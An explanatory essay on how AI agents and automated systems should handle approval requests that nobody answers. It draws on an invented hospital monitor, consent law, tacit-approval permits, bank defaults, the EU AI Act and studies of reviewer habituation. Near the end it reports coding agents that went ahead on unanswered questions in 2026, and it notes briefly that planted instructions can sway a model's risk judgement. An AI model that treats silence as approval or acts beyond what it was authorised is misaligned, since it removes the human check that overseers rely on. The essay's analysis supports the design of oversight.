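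People also need time to notice that something needs their attention and to understand it. In the drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues divided the drones' waiting time into three parts: time while the operator dealt with them, time in a queue, and time lost because the operator wasn't aware of the situation. The last was the largest. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that any prediction of how many drones one person can control has to account for such waits. In the example above, if recalling the background to each order added one minute to each check, the share of missed windows at ten requests an hour would rise from 19% to 43%.

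Giving people more control over the schedule can worsen their performance. One version of the drone software predicted when the operator would be too busy and suggested which targets to delay. Mitchell and colleagues expected this version to help, but operators performed worst with it because they tried to perfect the whole schedule and couldn't keep up. An option to ask for more time should therefore apply to one request and take one tap.

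If delay does no harm, the system can start each objection window when the person opens the notice. The employee would then check all six order changes by 09:18. If delay matters, the system should show the request with the nearest deadline first and send any the employee can't get to in time to someone else who still has time to judge them. It can also combine requests with the same cause, since a power cut that stops six refrigerators may need only one decision about vans. With three-minute checks and ten-minute windows, the system should open at most three windows at once for the same person.

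## Writing the policy that authorises proceeding without an answer

According to the cost calculation, sending the courier is the better choice when time runs out, but someone still has to authorise the monitor to spend the hospital's money. In practice, a programmer often makes that decision without realising it.

Agno's documentation has a sample in which a person confirms a deployment, the step that puts a new version of software into live use. If nobody answers within five minutes, the workflow approves the deployment. Another Agno sample cancels a deployment after two minutes without an answer. Apart from the time limit, the main difference is one word, "approve" or "cancel". A developer who copies the first sample has decided that the company will release unreviewed software whenever the reviewer doesn't answer within five minutes, and may not have the authority to decide that.

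### Why an approval rule doesn't cover silence

Suppose a company requires its finance manager to approve any refund over £500 that an AI system proposes. The rule covers what happens after a yes or a no. Read strictly, it also forbids the refund while there is no answer, but it doesn't specify whether the system should keep waiting, cancel the refund or ask someone else. The programmer still has to write code for that case, and might make it pay the refund.

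That code would remove the check from the refunds that nobody has looked at. Suppose five refunds in every 100 are wrong, and the manager catches every wrong one when answering. If the manager answers 90% of requests in time, one wrong refund gets through for every 200 requests. During the manager's holiday, when no requests are answered, that rises to ten. A fraudster who knew the holiday dates could wait until then to request a refund.

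A 95% approval rate doesn't justify proceeding without the manager's answer. It only predicts what that answer would be, and the company introduced the rule because of the other 5% of requests.

Contract law also separates what someone would have said from what they did say. In Felthouse v Bindley, an English case from 1862, a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. The nephew wanted to sell but didn't reply. He told his auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale, but the auctioneer sold it by mistake. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because the nephew had never told his uncle that he accepted.

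Silence does not ordinarily count as acceptance of an offer, and the person making the offer can't change that by saying it will. The exceptions mostly depend on something the silent person did earlier. US courts, for example, may treat silence as acceptance if someone took the benefit of a service knowing that the provider expected payment, or if the two sides' past dealings mean that a person who objects ought to say so.

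In the invented example, the monitor sends a message warning that a courier will leave at 02:15 if nobody answers. The warning is useful, but it doesn't authorise sending the courier. Someone entitled to commit the hospital's money must have authorised that beforehand.

Sorting actions by risk doesn't authorise an agent to proceed without an answer either. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need explicit approval because they are high-risk or irreversible. If a reviewer is unavailable, the guidance recommends asking a second one or falling back to a "safe default", but the operator still has to work out which default is safe.

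*What happens when nobody approves the agent* (El Bruno, 2026) gives a blunter rule: "Silence is not consent". El Bruno, a developer, wrote the post after someone at a live coding session asked what an agent should do if the user doesn't answer. In the accompanying sample, an agent requests approval for a simulated purchase of ten Microsoft shares. The program prompts the user up to five times, waits five seconds each time, and refuses the purchase if there is still no answer. The application sets these limits, so the language model can't change them.

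Refusing is a sensible default for a share purchase, but the sample also treats silence as an answer. Once the program has refused one request, it automatically refuses every later request arising from the same instruction. If a user looks away for 25 seconds, the agent may be unable to do anything that needs approval until the user gives it a new instruction.

### Whether holding needs permission too

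Where delay does harm, holding deserves the same scrutiny as proceeding, since nobody authorised the loss of £40,000 of medicine either. In those cases, somebody should sign for the decision to hold.

But when nobody has decided anything, holding is usually the better rule. If the monitor holds and the stock spoils, the broken refrigerator caused the loss, and the hospital is no worse off than if it had never bought the monitor. If the monitor destroys good stock, the monitor caused the loss. A faulty or hijacked system can also propose actions far more harmful than anything that would have happened without it. Holding also leaves a person free to approve the request later, whereas destroying medicine can't be undone.

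Neither reason always applies. If the hospital stopped its own night-time temperature checks when it bought the monitor, a monitor that waits for an answer leaves it worse off. Spoiled medicine is also as irreversible as a wasted courier fee and costs far more. Someone who has compared the two losses therefore needs to decide separately whether the courier can be sent without an answer.

### Medical research without consent

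US medical research has a detailed rule for acting when nobody can give permission. Researchers normally need informed consent from everyone they study, but a patient in cardiac arrest can't give it, and treatment may not be able to wait for a relative. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), a final rule from the US medicines regulator, created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement.

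The current text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. A review board, the committee that oversees research on people, must approve the study, and a licensed physician who isn't otherwise taking part must agree. The board has to find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory
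- earlier evidence supports the prospect that the study will directly benefit them
- the researchers could not have identified these patients beforehand and asked them
- the study could not practicably go ahead without the exception

The researchers must also use scientific evidence to define how long the treatment could still help. During that time, they have to try to reach the patient's legal representative and, if feasible, ask for consent. If no representative is reasonably available, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects. They later report these attempts to the board.

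They proceed without an answer only when they can obtain neither consent nor an objection. Even then, nobody claims that the patient agreed, because the board has waived consent. Software records should also distinguish a waiver from an agreement. Otherwise, the log of a timed-out request could show an approval that no person gave. An accurate entry would be "no answer, proceeded under the courier policy".

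The rule also requires researchers to consult the communities from which the patients will come and publish their plans before the study, and an independent committee must monitor the data. Researchers must tell the patient or family about the patient's inclusion as soon as feasible, and the patient or family can end it without penalty. A company that already has an application to study a drug must file a separate one to study it without consent, rather than amend the first.

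These conditions can discourage people from using a policy. *Research Without Consent* (2003), a review for emergency physicians, reports that the new US rules ended an almost four-year halt in resuscitation research, but that researchers had used them infrequently and saw many obstacles. If a hospital required as much before sending a £600 van, it would probably never send one. Scrutiny should increase with the harm an action could do to people who had no say in it.

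### Permits granted by silence

European Union law sometimes treats silence as approval. Under Article 13(4) of *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), which covers permits to provide services, an applicant is treated as having a permit if the authority doesn't respond in time. The authority can extend the time limit once if the case is complex, but it must explain the extension before the original limit expires.

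The European Union directive requires an authority, when it acknowledges an application, to state the time limit, the available means of redress and, where the rule applies, that the permit will be granted if the authority does not answer in time. The authority can hardly be surprised when that happens. Answering is also its job, and without the rule the applicant would suffer for its delay.

The directive allows other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. A neighbour who would suffer from a noisy business, for example, did not cause the authority's delay.

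France has a broader rule. Two months of silence from a public authority means acceptance, with several hundred exceptions, according to *Silence vaut acceptation*, a leaflet from the national lawyers' body, the Conseil national des barreaux. A French Sénat paper describes a bill whose sponsors called the principle virtuous but weakened by its many exceptions. The law committee didn't adopt the bill.

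An operator can avoid this problem by listing the few actions that may proceed without an answer and having the system hold on everything else. The system then waits if somebody forgets to list an action, but if the policy were a general permission with exceptions, forgetting an exception would let the system act without authority.

In *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb*, Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues (2013) evaluated tacit approval for the Dutch government, using 253 survey responses from public bodies and 16 interviews. They found that very few service permits had been granted through silence. The threat of such a permit seems to have mattered more, because officials didn't want to be responsible for the harm an unexamined permit might do to others.

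Schueler and colleagues report that the deadlines also had side effects. Time pressure sometimes threatened the quality of decisions, and authorities more often misused their power to pause the deadlines. Permits granted by silence were legally less certain than ordinary ones. Much of this evidence comes from officials' own accounts, and they credited faster decisions mostly to other efforts to improve public services. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much time the rule saved. People who review an AI system's requests might react similarly, for instance by pressing "wait" on everything.

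In 2025, the Dutch government opposed bringing back tacit approval for the technical side of building permits. In *Vragen van het lid Welzijn* (Welzijn and Keijzer, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, housing minister Keijzer explains that these permits now mostly concern blocks of flats, and that granting one before anyone has checked the technical requirements is too risky. Authorities already decided more than 95% of such applications on time, so tacit approval would have removed little delay. European rules also require an assessment first for some projects with significant environmental effects, which rules out tacit approval for them.

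Welzijn, a member of parliament, had proposed a form of escalation: if the municipality missed its deadline, the decision would move to the minister. Keijzer objected that the decision would still need local knowledge, such as soil conditions, and that a municipality might grant a permit a day or two after losing the power to do so. An AI system that passes a request to a second person can cause the same confusion if the first person answers late. The policy should state whether the first person may still answer, and whose answer counts if the two disagree.

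### Cheques that nobody has decided on

Positive pay is a banking service in which customers choose beforehand what the bank will do if they don't answer. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank compares each cheque that arrives with the list. Under one US bank's terms, BMO's *Positive Pay Service Description* (2023), the customer receives a list of mismatches on the next business day and has until 2 p.m. to tell the bank to pay or return each one. If the customer gives no instruction, the bank applies the default the customer chose in writing, either "Pay" or "Return".

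The customer also names up to four people who can receive the list and answer. The customer agrees that BMO isn't liable for paying a forged cheque under a "Pay" default, for returning a genuine one under "Return", or for a notice that fails to arrive. A company that chose "Pay" could therefore lose money to a forger because it never received the notice.

Suppose a mismatched cheque is for $5,000, and returning a genuine one costs the company $50 in fees and explanations. "Return" is then the cheaper default if more than about 1% of mismatched cheques are forged. Chase's *Positive Pay* tells customers that the bank will return every mismatched cheque they don't make a decision on.

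The best default can differ even within one account. According to *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, a help page from another US bank, the bank returns cheques and electronic debits still awaiting the company's decision, which would take money out of the account, but lets electronic credits through. One default for all three would either expose the company to fraud or turn away money its customers had sent.

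### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU's AI Act has a whole article on human oversight, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the human doesn't answer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

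- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

Article 14 contains nothing on how long a system should wait for an answer, what it should do if none comes, or whether silence can count as approval. Its wording would support an operator's argument that an objection window is enough, because the overseer has a chance to stop the action. It would also support a regulator's reply that nobody is effectively overseeing a system that acts while its only overseer is asleep.

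It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so it can't proceed if they don't answer. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

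Elsewhere, the Act does treat silence as permission. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, certain supplementary rules from the Commission take effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Act has no such rule for when a person overseeing an AI system doesn't respond.

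The same amendment postponed Article 14. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the article, and these could cover unanswered requests.

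### A policy for the courier

Until a law settles the question, operators have to write their own rules. AWS gives advice on a similar arrangement, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of actions once and the agent then repeats it without asking. Such an approval should cover a specific command or resource, and the operator should be able to audit and revoke it. AWS advises against approving all future actions of one type, because that removes human oversight of all those actions.

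The table contains a policy for the invented courier.

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named action | Send one van from either of two named firms to move the contents of refrigerator 2 to the agreed site |
| Conditions | The alarm is still active at minute 65, the other site has confirmed that it has room, and neither pharmacist has answered |
| Harm of delay | Up to £40,000 of stock will spoil at minute 120, and a van that leaves after minute 75 will be too late |
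| Contact attempts | A message to the on-call pharmacist at once, and a landline call to a second pharmacist at minute 30 |
| Limits | £600 a trip, one trip per alarm and three trips a year, with a review after the second |
| Excluded actions | Destroying stock, ordering replacements or using any other site |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, with a named deputy |
| Notice afterwards | A message to both pharmacists when the van leaves, and a report to the owner by 09:00 |
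| Undoing | Either pharmacist can turn the van round, but the hospital still pays the fee |
| Expiry | Six months after the owner signs, or earlier if the hospital replaces the monitor or changes the other site |

The policy also needs a sentence saying what happens when a clause isn't met, such as "The monitor holds and keeps calling both pharmacists." By signing the policy, the chief pharmacist accepts responsibility for holding in those cases as well as for sending the van when every clause is met.

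Ordinary code should check the policy's conditions, and the language model shouldn't be able to override the result. AWS warns that a model can misjudge an action's risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. Its tier guidance recommends enforcing such rules at a gateway that every action must pass through.

A refusal must also stay in force when later requests go unanswered. Suppose the pharmacist answers NO at 01:20 and goes back to sleep, and the monitor sends a new request at 01:25. If the monitor could send the van when the second request went unanswered, it could override a clear refusal just by asking again. El Bruno's sample prevents this by keeping a refusal in force until the user gives a new instruction. The hospital could let the monitor ask again if the temperature rose sharply, but the monitor should then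 hold unless somebody says yes.

The condition about the other site gives the people there a say, because this hospital's chief pharmacist can't agree to anything on their behalf.

The entry on harm from delay should state a deadline and the amount of harm, and cite evidence of the kind the next section describes, because a vague entry such as "Delay could be serious" would justify almost anything.

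The policy should also cover messages that fail to go out. If a power cut stops both the refrigerator and the hospital's messaging system, a rule that both pharmacists must have received the request would forbid the van when the hospital most needs it. The policy should instead require the monitor to try both channels and record any failure. The owner should then have the fault repaired promptly, or the monitor would send a van after every alarm without asking anybody.

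Whoever signs this policy approves an unknown number of couriers without knowing the dates or circumstances, so the authority to approve a single trip with those details known may not be enough. With the invented reply times and this calling schedule, neither pharmacist answers by minute 65 in 3.6% of alarms. At two alarms a month, the hospital should expect about one unapproved courier a year.

The chance of needing a fourth trip in the same year is about 1%. If it happens, a broken sensor or a disconnected phone is a more likely cause than bad luck. But the limit can also do harm, because after three trips the monitor will hold, and the next unanswered alarm could cost £40,000. The review after the second trip gives the owner time to repair the fault or raise the limit.

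The policy's owner should be someone who could have approved the action and who answers for both possible losses. The chief pharmacist is a good choice if the courier fee and the medicines come out of the same budget. The monitor's supplier would be a poor choice, because a customer may blame it for spoiled stock but is unlikely to notice an occasional wasted £600 courier fee.

The message to the pharmacists should say that the van left without an answer and give the driver's phone number, so that a pharmacist who wakes at 02:20 and knows the alarm was false can turn the van round. An answer from either pharmacist should count if it arrives before the van leaves. If they disagree, the first answer should stand until they have spoken to each other.

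**Expiry.** An expiry date makes the owner review the policy after prices, staff or equipment have changed. But once the policy expires, the monitor goes back to waiting for an answer, so the hospital could lose its stock if the owner forgets to renew. Automatic stop orders cause a similar problem when they end treatments that patients still need. Renewing the policy automatically would avoid this but could keep a bad policy in force for years.

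Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission's power to adopt supplementary rules renews automatically every five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before each period ends. A hospital could use a smaller version, in which the monitor would remind the chief pharmacist a month before the policy expired. If the chief pharmacist didn't answer, the policy would continue once for 30 days and the reminder would go to their manager.

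### Why the hospital should refuse a policy for destruction

A chief pharmacist writing the same policy for destroying suspect stock would struggle to identify any harm from delay, because the stock can be locked away overnight without missing a deadline.

The entry for undoing would be blank, and a limit of one action a night would still allow a £40,000 mistake.

Destroying the medicine would also remove the evidence of a mistake. If the monitor sends a van because of a false alarm, the hospital will find a working refrigerator in the morning and can count the error. But nobody can test good medicine after it has been destroyed, so the hospital may go on believing that the readings were right.

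A full cupboard would be a reason to act overnight, but the hospital could authorise the monitor to have the stock moved to a second locked container instead of destroyed. Destruction should stay on the list of excluded actions, so that a programmer who later adds a time limit to all the monitor's requests can see that the monitor must never have stock destroyed because a request went unanswered.

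## Gathering evidence before and after the default is switched on

The chief pharmacist of the fictional hospital accepts three claims by signing the courier policy: the stock will spoil unless a van leaves by minute 75, the monitor makes good decisions when nobody checks them, and nobody could have reached a pharmacist in time. The hospital can test all three, and the easiest tests may show that it hardly needs the policy.

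To check the deadline, staff could fill a spare refrigerator with bottles of water, put a temperature logger inside and switch off the power overnight. If the contents stayed cold for four hours instead of two, the van could leave two hours later, and a pharmacist would almost always have answered by then. The manufacturers may also have data showing that some of the medicines survive several hours of warmth, in which case the loss would be less than £40,000.

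The hospital should ask the pharmacist the next morning about every request that went unanswered, to find out whether anybody could have been reached. If most of the missed alarms went to phones on silent, making the alarms audible would help more than a policy on unanswered requests.

Finding out whether the monitor chooses well is much harder, because the hospital has the least information about the cases the policy covers.

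### Why answered requests are a poor guide

Comparing the monitor's proposals with the pharmacists' answers may not show how well the monitor will handle unanswered requests, the only ones on which it will act alone. Those requests tend to come when staff are busier or asleep, and they may involve different faults.

The table shows 1,000 invented alarms. A choice is wrong if a careful pharmacist with the same readings would have refused it, so sending a van for a false alarm that looked real doesn't count. Suppose the monitor sometimes mistakes the refrigerator's nightly defrosting for a failure.

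| | Answered requests | Wrong choices | Unanswered requests | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 598 | 6 (1%) | 2 | 0 |
| Night | 320 | 32 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Total | 918 | 38 (4.1%) | 82 | 8 (9.8%) |

The hospital normally sees only the results for answered requests, where the error rate is 4.1%. The rate for unanswered requests is more than twice as high because nearly all of them come at night, when the monitor makes more errors. Among night alarms, the monitor does no worse on the unanswered ones.

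*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes get recorded. Medical researchers have long known one version of it as verification bias. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test for a disease, a cheaper test can look more or less accurate than it is.

In this example, the hospital could correct the error by applying the night-time rate to the unanswered night alarms. That works only if the monitor is as likely to be right about unanswered night alarms as about answered ones, and if there are enough answered night alarms to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar assumptions to get a single estimate. When a decision-maker, such as a judge, knows things that are missing from the records, the paper can give only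 partial answers, and only for some measures of error.

A pharmacist may also know that an engineer is working on the refrigerator and ignore the alarm, so that a false alarm goes unanswered because it is false. The hospital can't detect this from the answered requests, however many it has.

Two systems that look equally good on cases with known outcomes can differ on cases with unknown ones. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Prediction models that ranked the known cases about equally well could give substantially different chances of recovery for the unknown ones.

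Even an approval doesn't prove the system was right, because people may approve out of habit or under pressure to deliver, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

### A trial in which the system only records

The hospital can study unanswered requests directly if the monitor takes no action and records what it would have done. Medical researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode.

*The silent trial* shows why it is worth testing a model on new cases before anyone acts on its output. A hospital team had developed a model to detect blocked kidneys in infants, and ran it on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions. Its score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences,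 the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar arrangement in the UK's National Health Service. Radiologists couldn't see the AI system's output, so it couldn't delay care or influence their judgement. Staff reviewed the output afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

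At the time limit in the courier trial, the monitor would record which van it would have booked, the temperature readings, whether the other site had room, and every attempt to reach a pharmacist. Two pharmacists who hadn't been on call would later read each record up to that minute and decide whether they would have sent the van. The hospital should mix in some alarms for which the monitor would have sent nothing, so that the reviewers can't agree every time by default.

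The reviewers shouldn't know whether the refrigerator had really failed. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to mark decisions in six invented cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered and others that the patient got worse because of a clot. Across the six cases, the trainees' decisions were the same in both versions, but the average mark was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25, below the pass mark of 6, after a bad one. The supervisors marked each case again after writing feedback, and this made no significant difference, so asking reviewers to think harder may not remove the bias.

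Once the reviewers have recorded their verdicts, the hospital can add the outcomes and work out how many of the alarms were real. The verdicts are still opinions. Shen and colleagues treat expert assessments as imperfect evidence rather than the truth, using assessments from earlier clinical research in which several experts had judged each patient whose outcome was unknown. If the two pharmacists disagree about an alarm, the hospital should calculate the error rate twice, once counting that alarm as a mistake and once not.

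A silent trial can't show whether the courier would have arrived or whether the medicines would have survived the journey. It also can't show how pharmacists will behave once the system sends a van when a request goes unanswered, because it doesn't send one during the trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for seeing how a model behaves in new conditions, but treats measuring its effect on patients as a separate and more expensive step.

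If the monitor held on 60 unanswered courier requests during the trial, the hospital would lose about £1.7 million on average, whereas sending 60 vans would cost £36,000. The hospital should therefore pay a night manager to decide whether to send a van after the monitor has recorded its own choice. The destruction request is much better suited to an ordinary silent trial because holding on it costs so little.

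### How many unanswered cases are enough

Suppose the reviewers find no wrong choices among n unanswered requests. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the hospital needs about 60 unanswered requests without a mistake.

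With two alarms a month, of which 8.2% go unanswered, the invented hospital would need 30 years. The table shows how long a group of hospitals with a combined 200 alarms a year would need, depending on whether the monitor also pages a second pharmacist at minute 30.

| Error rate to rule out | Unanswered cases needed, with no mistakes | Years if 8.2% go unanswered | Years if 1.8% go unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
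| 5% | 60 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 1% | 300 | 18 | 82 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 37 | 164 |

Paging a second pharmacist makes the evidence slower to collect, but it also makes the default matter less often.

These times apply only if the monitor makes no mistakes. A single mistake raises the number of cases needed for the 5% target from about 60 to 93, and a monitor with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 cases without a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, so if one power cut sets off alarms on six refrigerators, the group should count it as one case.

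The right target depends on the action, so it won't always be 5%. Sending the courier is worthwhile if more than 1.5% of unanswered alarms are real failures. If two of the first ten were real, the 95% lower confidence limit would be 3.7%, which is above that threshold. The group could collect ten cases in about seven months. Destroying stock is worthwhile only if the monitor is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, and showing that would take 37 years of perfect decisions if unanswered requests arrived at the same rate. An operator usually needs little evidence to justify a cheap action that prevents a large loss, but may never collect enough to justify one that could cause a large loss.

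### Drills, shared records and old cases

Few operators will wait 3.7 years, and the supplier may replace the AI model several times before then. Other kinds of evidence can partly make up for a shorter wait.

If each of eight hospitals held one unannounced drill a fortnight, the group would have another 208 reply times a year. The drills could also include requests that the pharmacist ought to refuse, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where the dangerous command appeared only as text in the request, so approving it did no damage. But drills don't reproduce failures such as a phone losing power, and too many of them would teach pharmacists that an alarm at 3 a.m. is probably a test. Drills are also a poor test of how well the monitor chooses, because somebody has written the alarm in advance.

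Hospitals that pool their records reach 60 cases sooner, but the 5% limit then applies to the group's average error rate. With eight hospitals, each would contribute seven or eight cases. Even if all of them are error-free, that is too few to rule out an error rate of about a third at any one hospital. A hospital with an unusual refrigerator or an unreliable sensor should therefore not rely on the others' results.

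**Old cases.** The group can run the current monitor on past alarms, including those that nobody answered. This takes an afternoon rather than years, but the kidney model's score of 0.90 also came from old data. Old cases are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system. When the supplier updates the model, the group can run both versions on every stored alarm and have the reviewers judge the cases where their results differ.

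### What people do once silence means yes

Once the monitor can act without an answer, a pharmacist who wants the van has less reason to get up and answer. If enough people stop answering, the policy will apply to many requests that somebody saw and could have checked.

Research on defaults gives some reason to expect this. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The studies compared giving people an option only if they asked for it with giving it to them unless they declined. For yes-or-no choices, making the option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 showing a significant increase, ten no significant effect and two a significant decrease.

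Researchers disagree about the size of the average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. After they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect for the category that includes defaults fell from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) replies that such low averages come from assuming that effects are spread symmetrically, which implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Both analyses find that effects differ greatly between studies, so an operator can't apply an average from this research to a pharmacy.

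*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) criticises some researchers' description of default effects as "law-like". In its experiments, defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and little or none when they had longer. People may therefore rely on the default most when the objection window is short.

People do override defaults that cost them money. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied US retirement plans, some of which raised workers' contributions automatically unless the workers opted out. Only 40% of the workers with that default accepted the first increase.

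People may supervise AI agents less closely as they gain experience with them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code. But the proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

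The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of the reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, perhaps because the reviewers had more work waiting. If a company had used the early figures to set a 12-hour limit, more than half of the later reviews would have missed it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users approved individual actions less often but interrupted more. New users let Claude Code run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of its turns to 9%. However, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake.

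None of these studies tested what happens when silence starts to count as approval after a set time. The change could even have the opposite effect and prompt people to answer, as with the Dutch officials who seem to have answered on time because they feared what a tacit permit might allow.

The consequences of unanswered requests depend on what the person was there to catch. If pharmacists deliberately ignored one request in five, the share unanswered by minute 75 would rise from 8% to 27%, but the average cost of an alarm would rise only from £435 to £468. If the company that requires approval for refunds let its software pay them on timeout, it would suffer more. Three times as many wrong refunds would get through if the finance manager answered 70% of requests instead of 90%.

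An operator with enough requests can measure the effect by switching on the new default for half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how often people in each half open a request without answering it. A company whose agents send thousands of requests a week could do this in days. The hospital group, with 200 alarms a year, would detect only a large change.

### What to watch after launch

The table applies to the invented hospital group after it adopts the courier policy, with a second pharmacist at minute 30 and a time limit of 65 minutes.

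| Figure | What to expect | What returns the monitor to holding |
|---|---|---|
| Vans sent on timeout | 3.6% of alarms, or about two a quarter | Six in one quarter |
| Late refusals | Three in ten late answers, because three in ten alarms are false | Seven out of ten late answers |
| Reversals | An occasional van turned round after a false alarm | Two in a year for any other reason, such as no room at the other site |
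| Reply times | Half of the first pharmacist's replies within 21 minutes | A median above 35 minutes over a quarter |
| Harm under each default | Up to £600 for a wasted van, or £40,000 if the monitor holds during a real failure | Any loss the policy didn't foresee, such as medicine spoiled in the van |

If nothing had changed, the chance of six vans in a given quarter would be about 1%, as would the chance of seven refusals in a given set of ten late answers. Either result is a good reason to stop and look for a fault.

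Late answers are especially valuable because they are the only opinions the group gets from people who didn't respond in time, so the monitor should keep accepting them after the van has left. If no answer ever comes, someone should show the pharmacist the original readings the next day and, before revealing what happened, ask what they would have done.

Reversals are a less reliable measure of mistakes. A pharmacist who wakes to find that an unnecessary van has arrived may not bother to report it. If nobody can undo an action, there will be no reversals however many mistakes the system makes.

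Comparing the harm under two defaults is difficult if people choose which one to use. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions that used its automatic check. It graded each session's harm from 0 to 10 and separately recorded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. But the sample contained only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The hospital group has an easier task because staff can check after each van goes out whether the refrigerator had actually failed.

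The monitor would send only about seven vans a year without approval, so somebody should review every one. Even if it began making the wrong choice 20% of the time, it would have a 21% chance of making no mistakes in a year, so a count of errors could easily miss the problem. Some events, such as sending a van after a pharmacist has said no, should stop the monitor the first time they happen.

The group should set these thresholds before launch. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a well-known 1988 experiment, also describes research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them little information. A hospital could similarly abandon a good policy after one embarrassing incident involving a van, or keep a bad one because its first few guesses were lucky.

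Software should apply the thresholds, since the people who would otherwise do so may be the ones who aren't answering. In a simple version of this, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Only blocked actions count, so harmful actions that the check let through wouldn't trigger the switch.

Going back to holding is safe for the destruction request, but for the courier it brings back the risk of losing £40,000. The group should therefore arrange for the night manager from the trial to take over unanswered requests on the same night the monitor stops acting alone. The monitor should resume sending vans without an answer only after the policy's owner has found the cause and signed for the change.

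## The coding assistants that answered their own questions in 2026

In early July 2026, Claude Code began continuing without an answer if a user didn't respond to one of its questions within a minute. Anthropic hadn't told users about the change. Users of Cursor and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also found their agents moving on from unanswered questions that year, though the causes were different.

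All three agents can stop partway through a task and ask the user to choose between options, such as two designs for a new feature. They ask separately for permission to run a command or change a file. Most of the problems in 2026 involved the first kind of request.

### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, closed a question after 60 seconds without a response. The model then received a message that the user might be away from the keyboard, which ended "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) takes this wording from an analysis of the program's code that Olaf Alders, a developer, published on 17 July. (The article's title overstates the case, because the timer answered questions and didn't touch permission prompts.)

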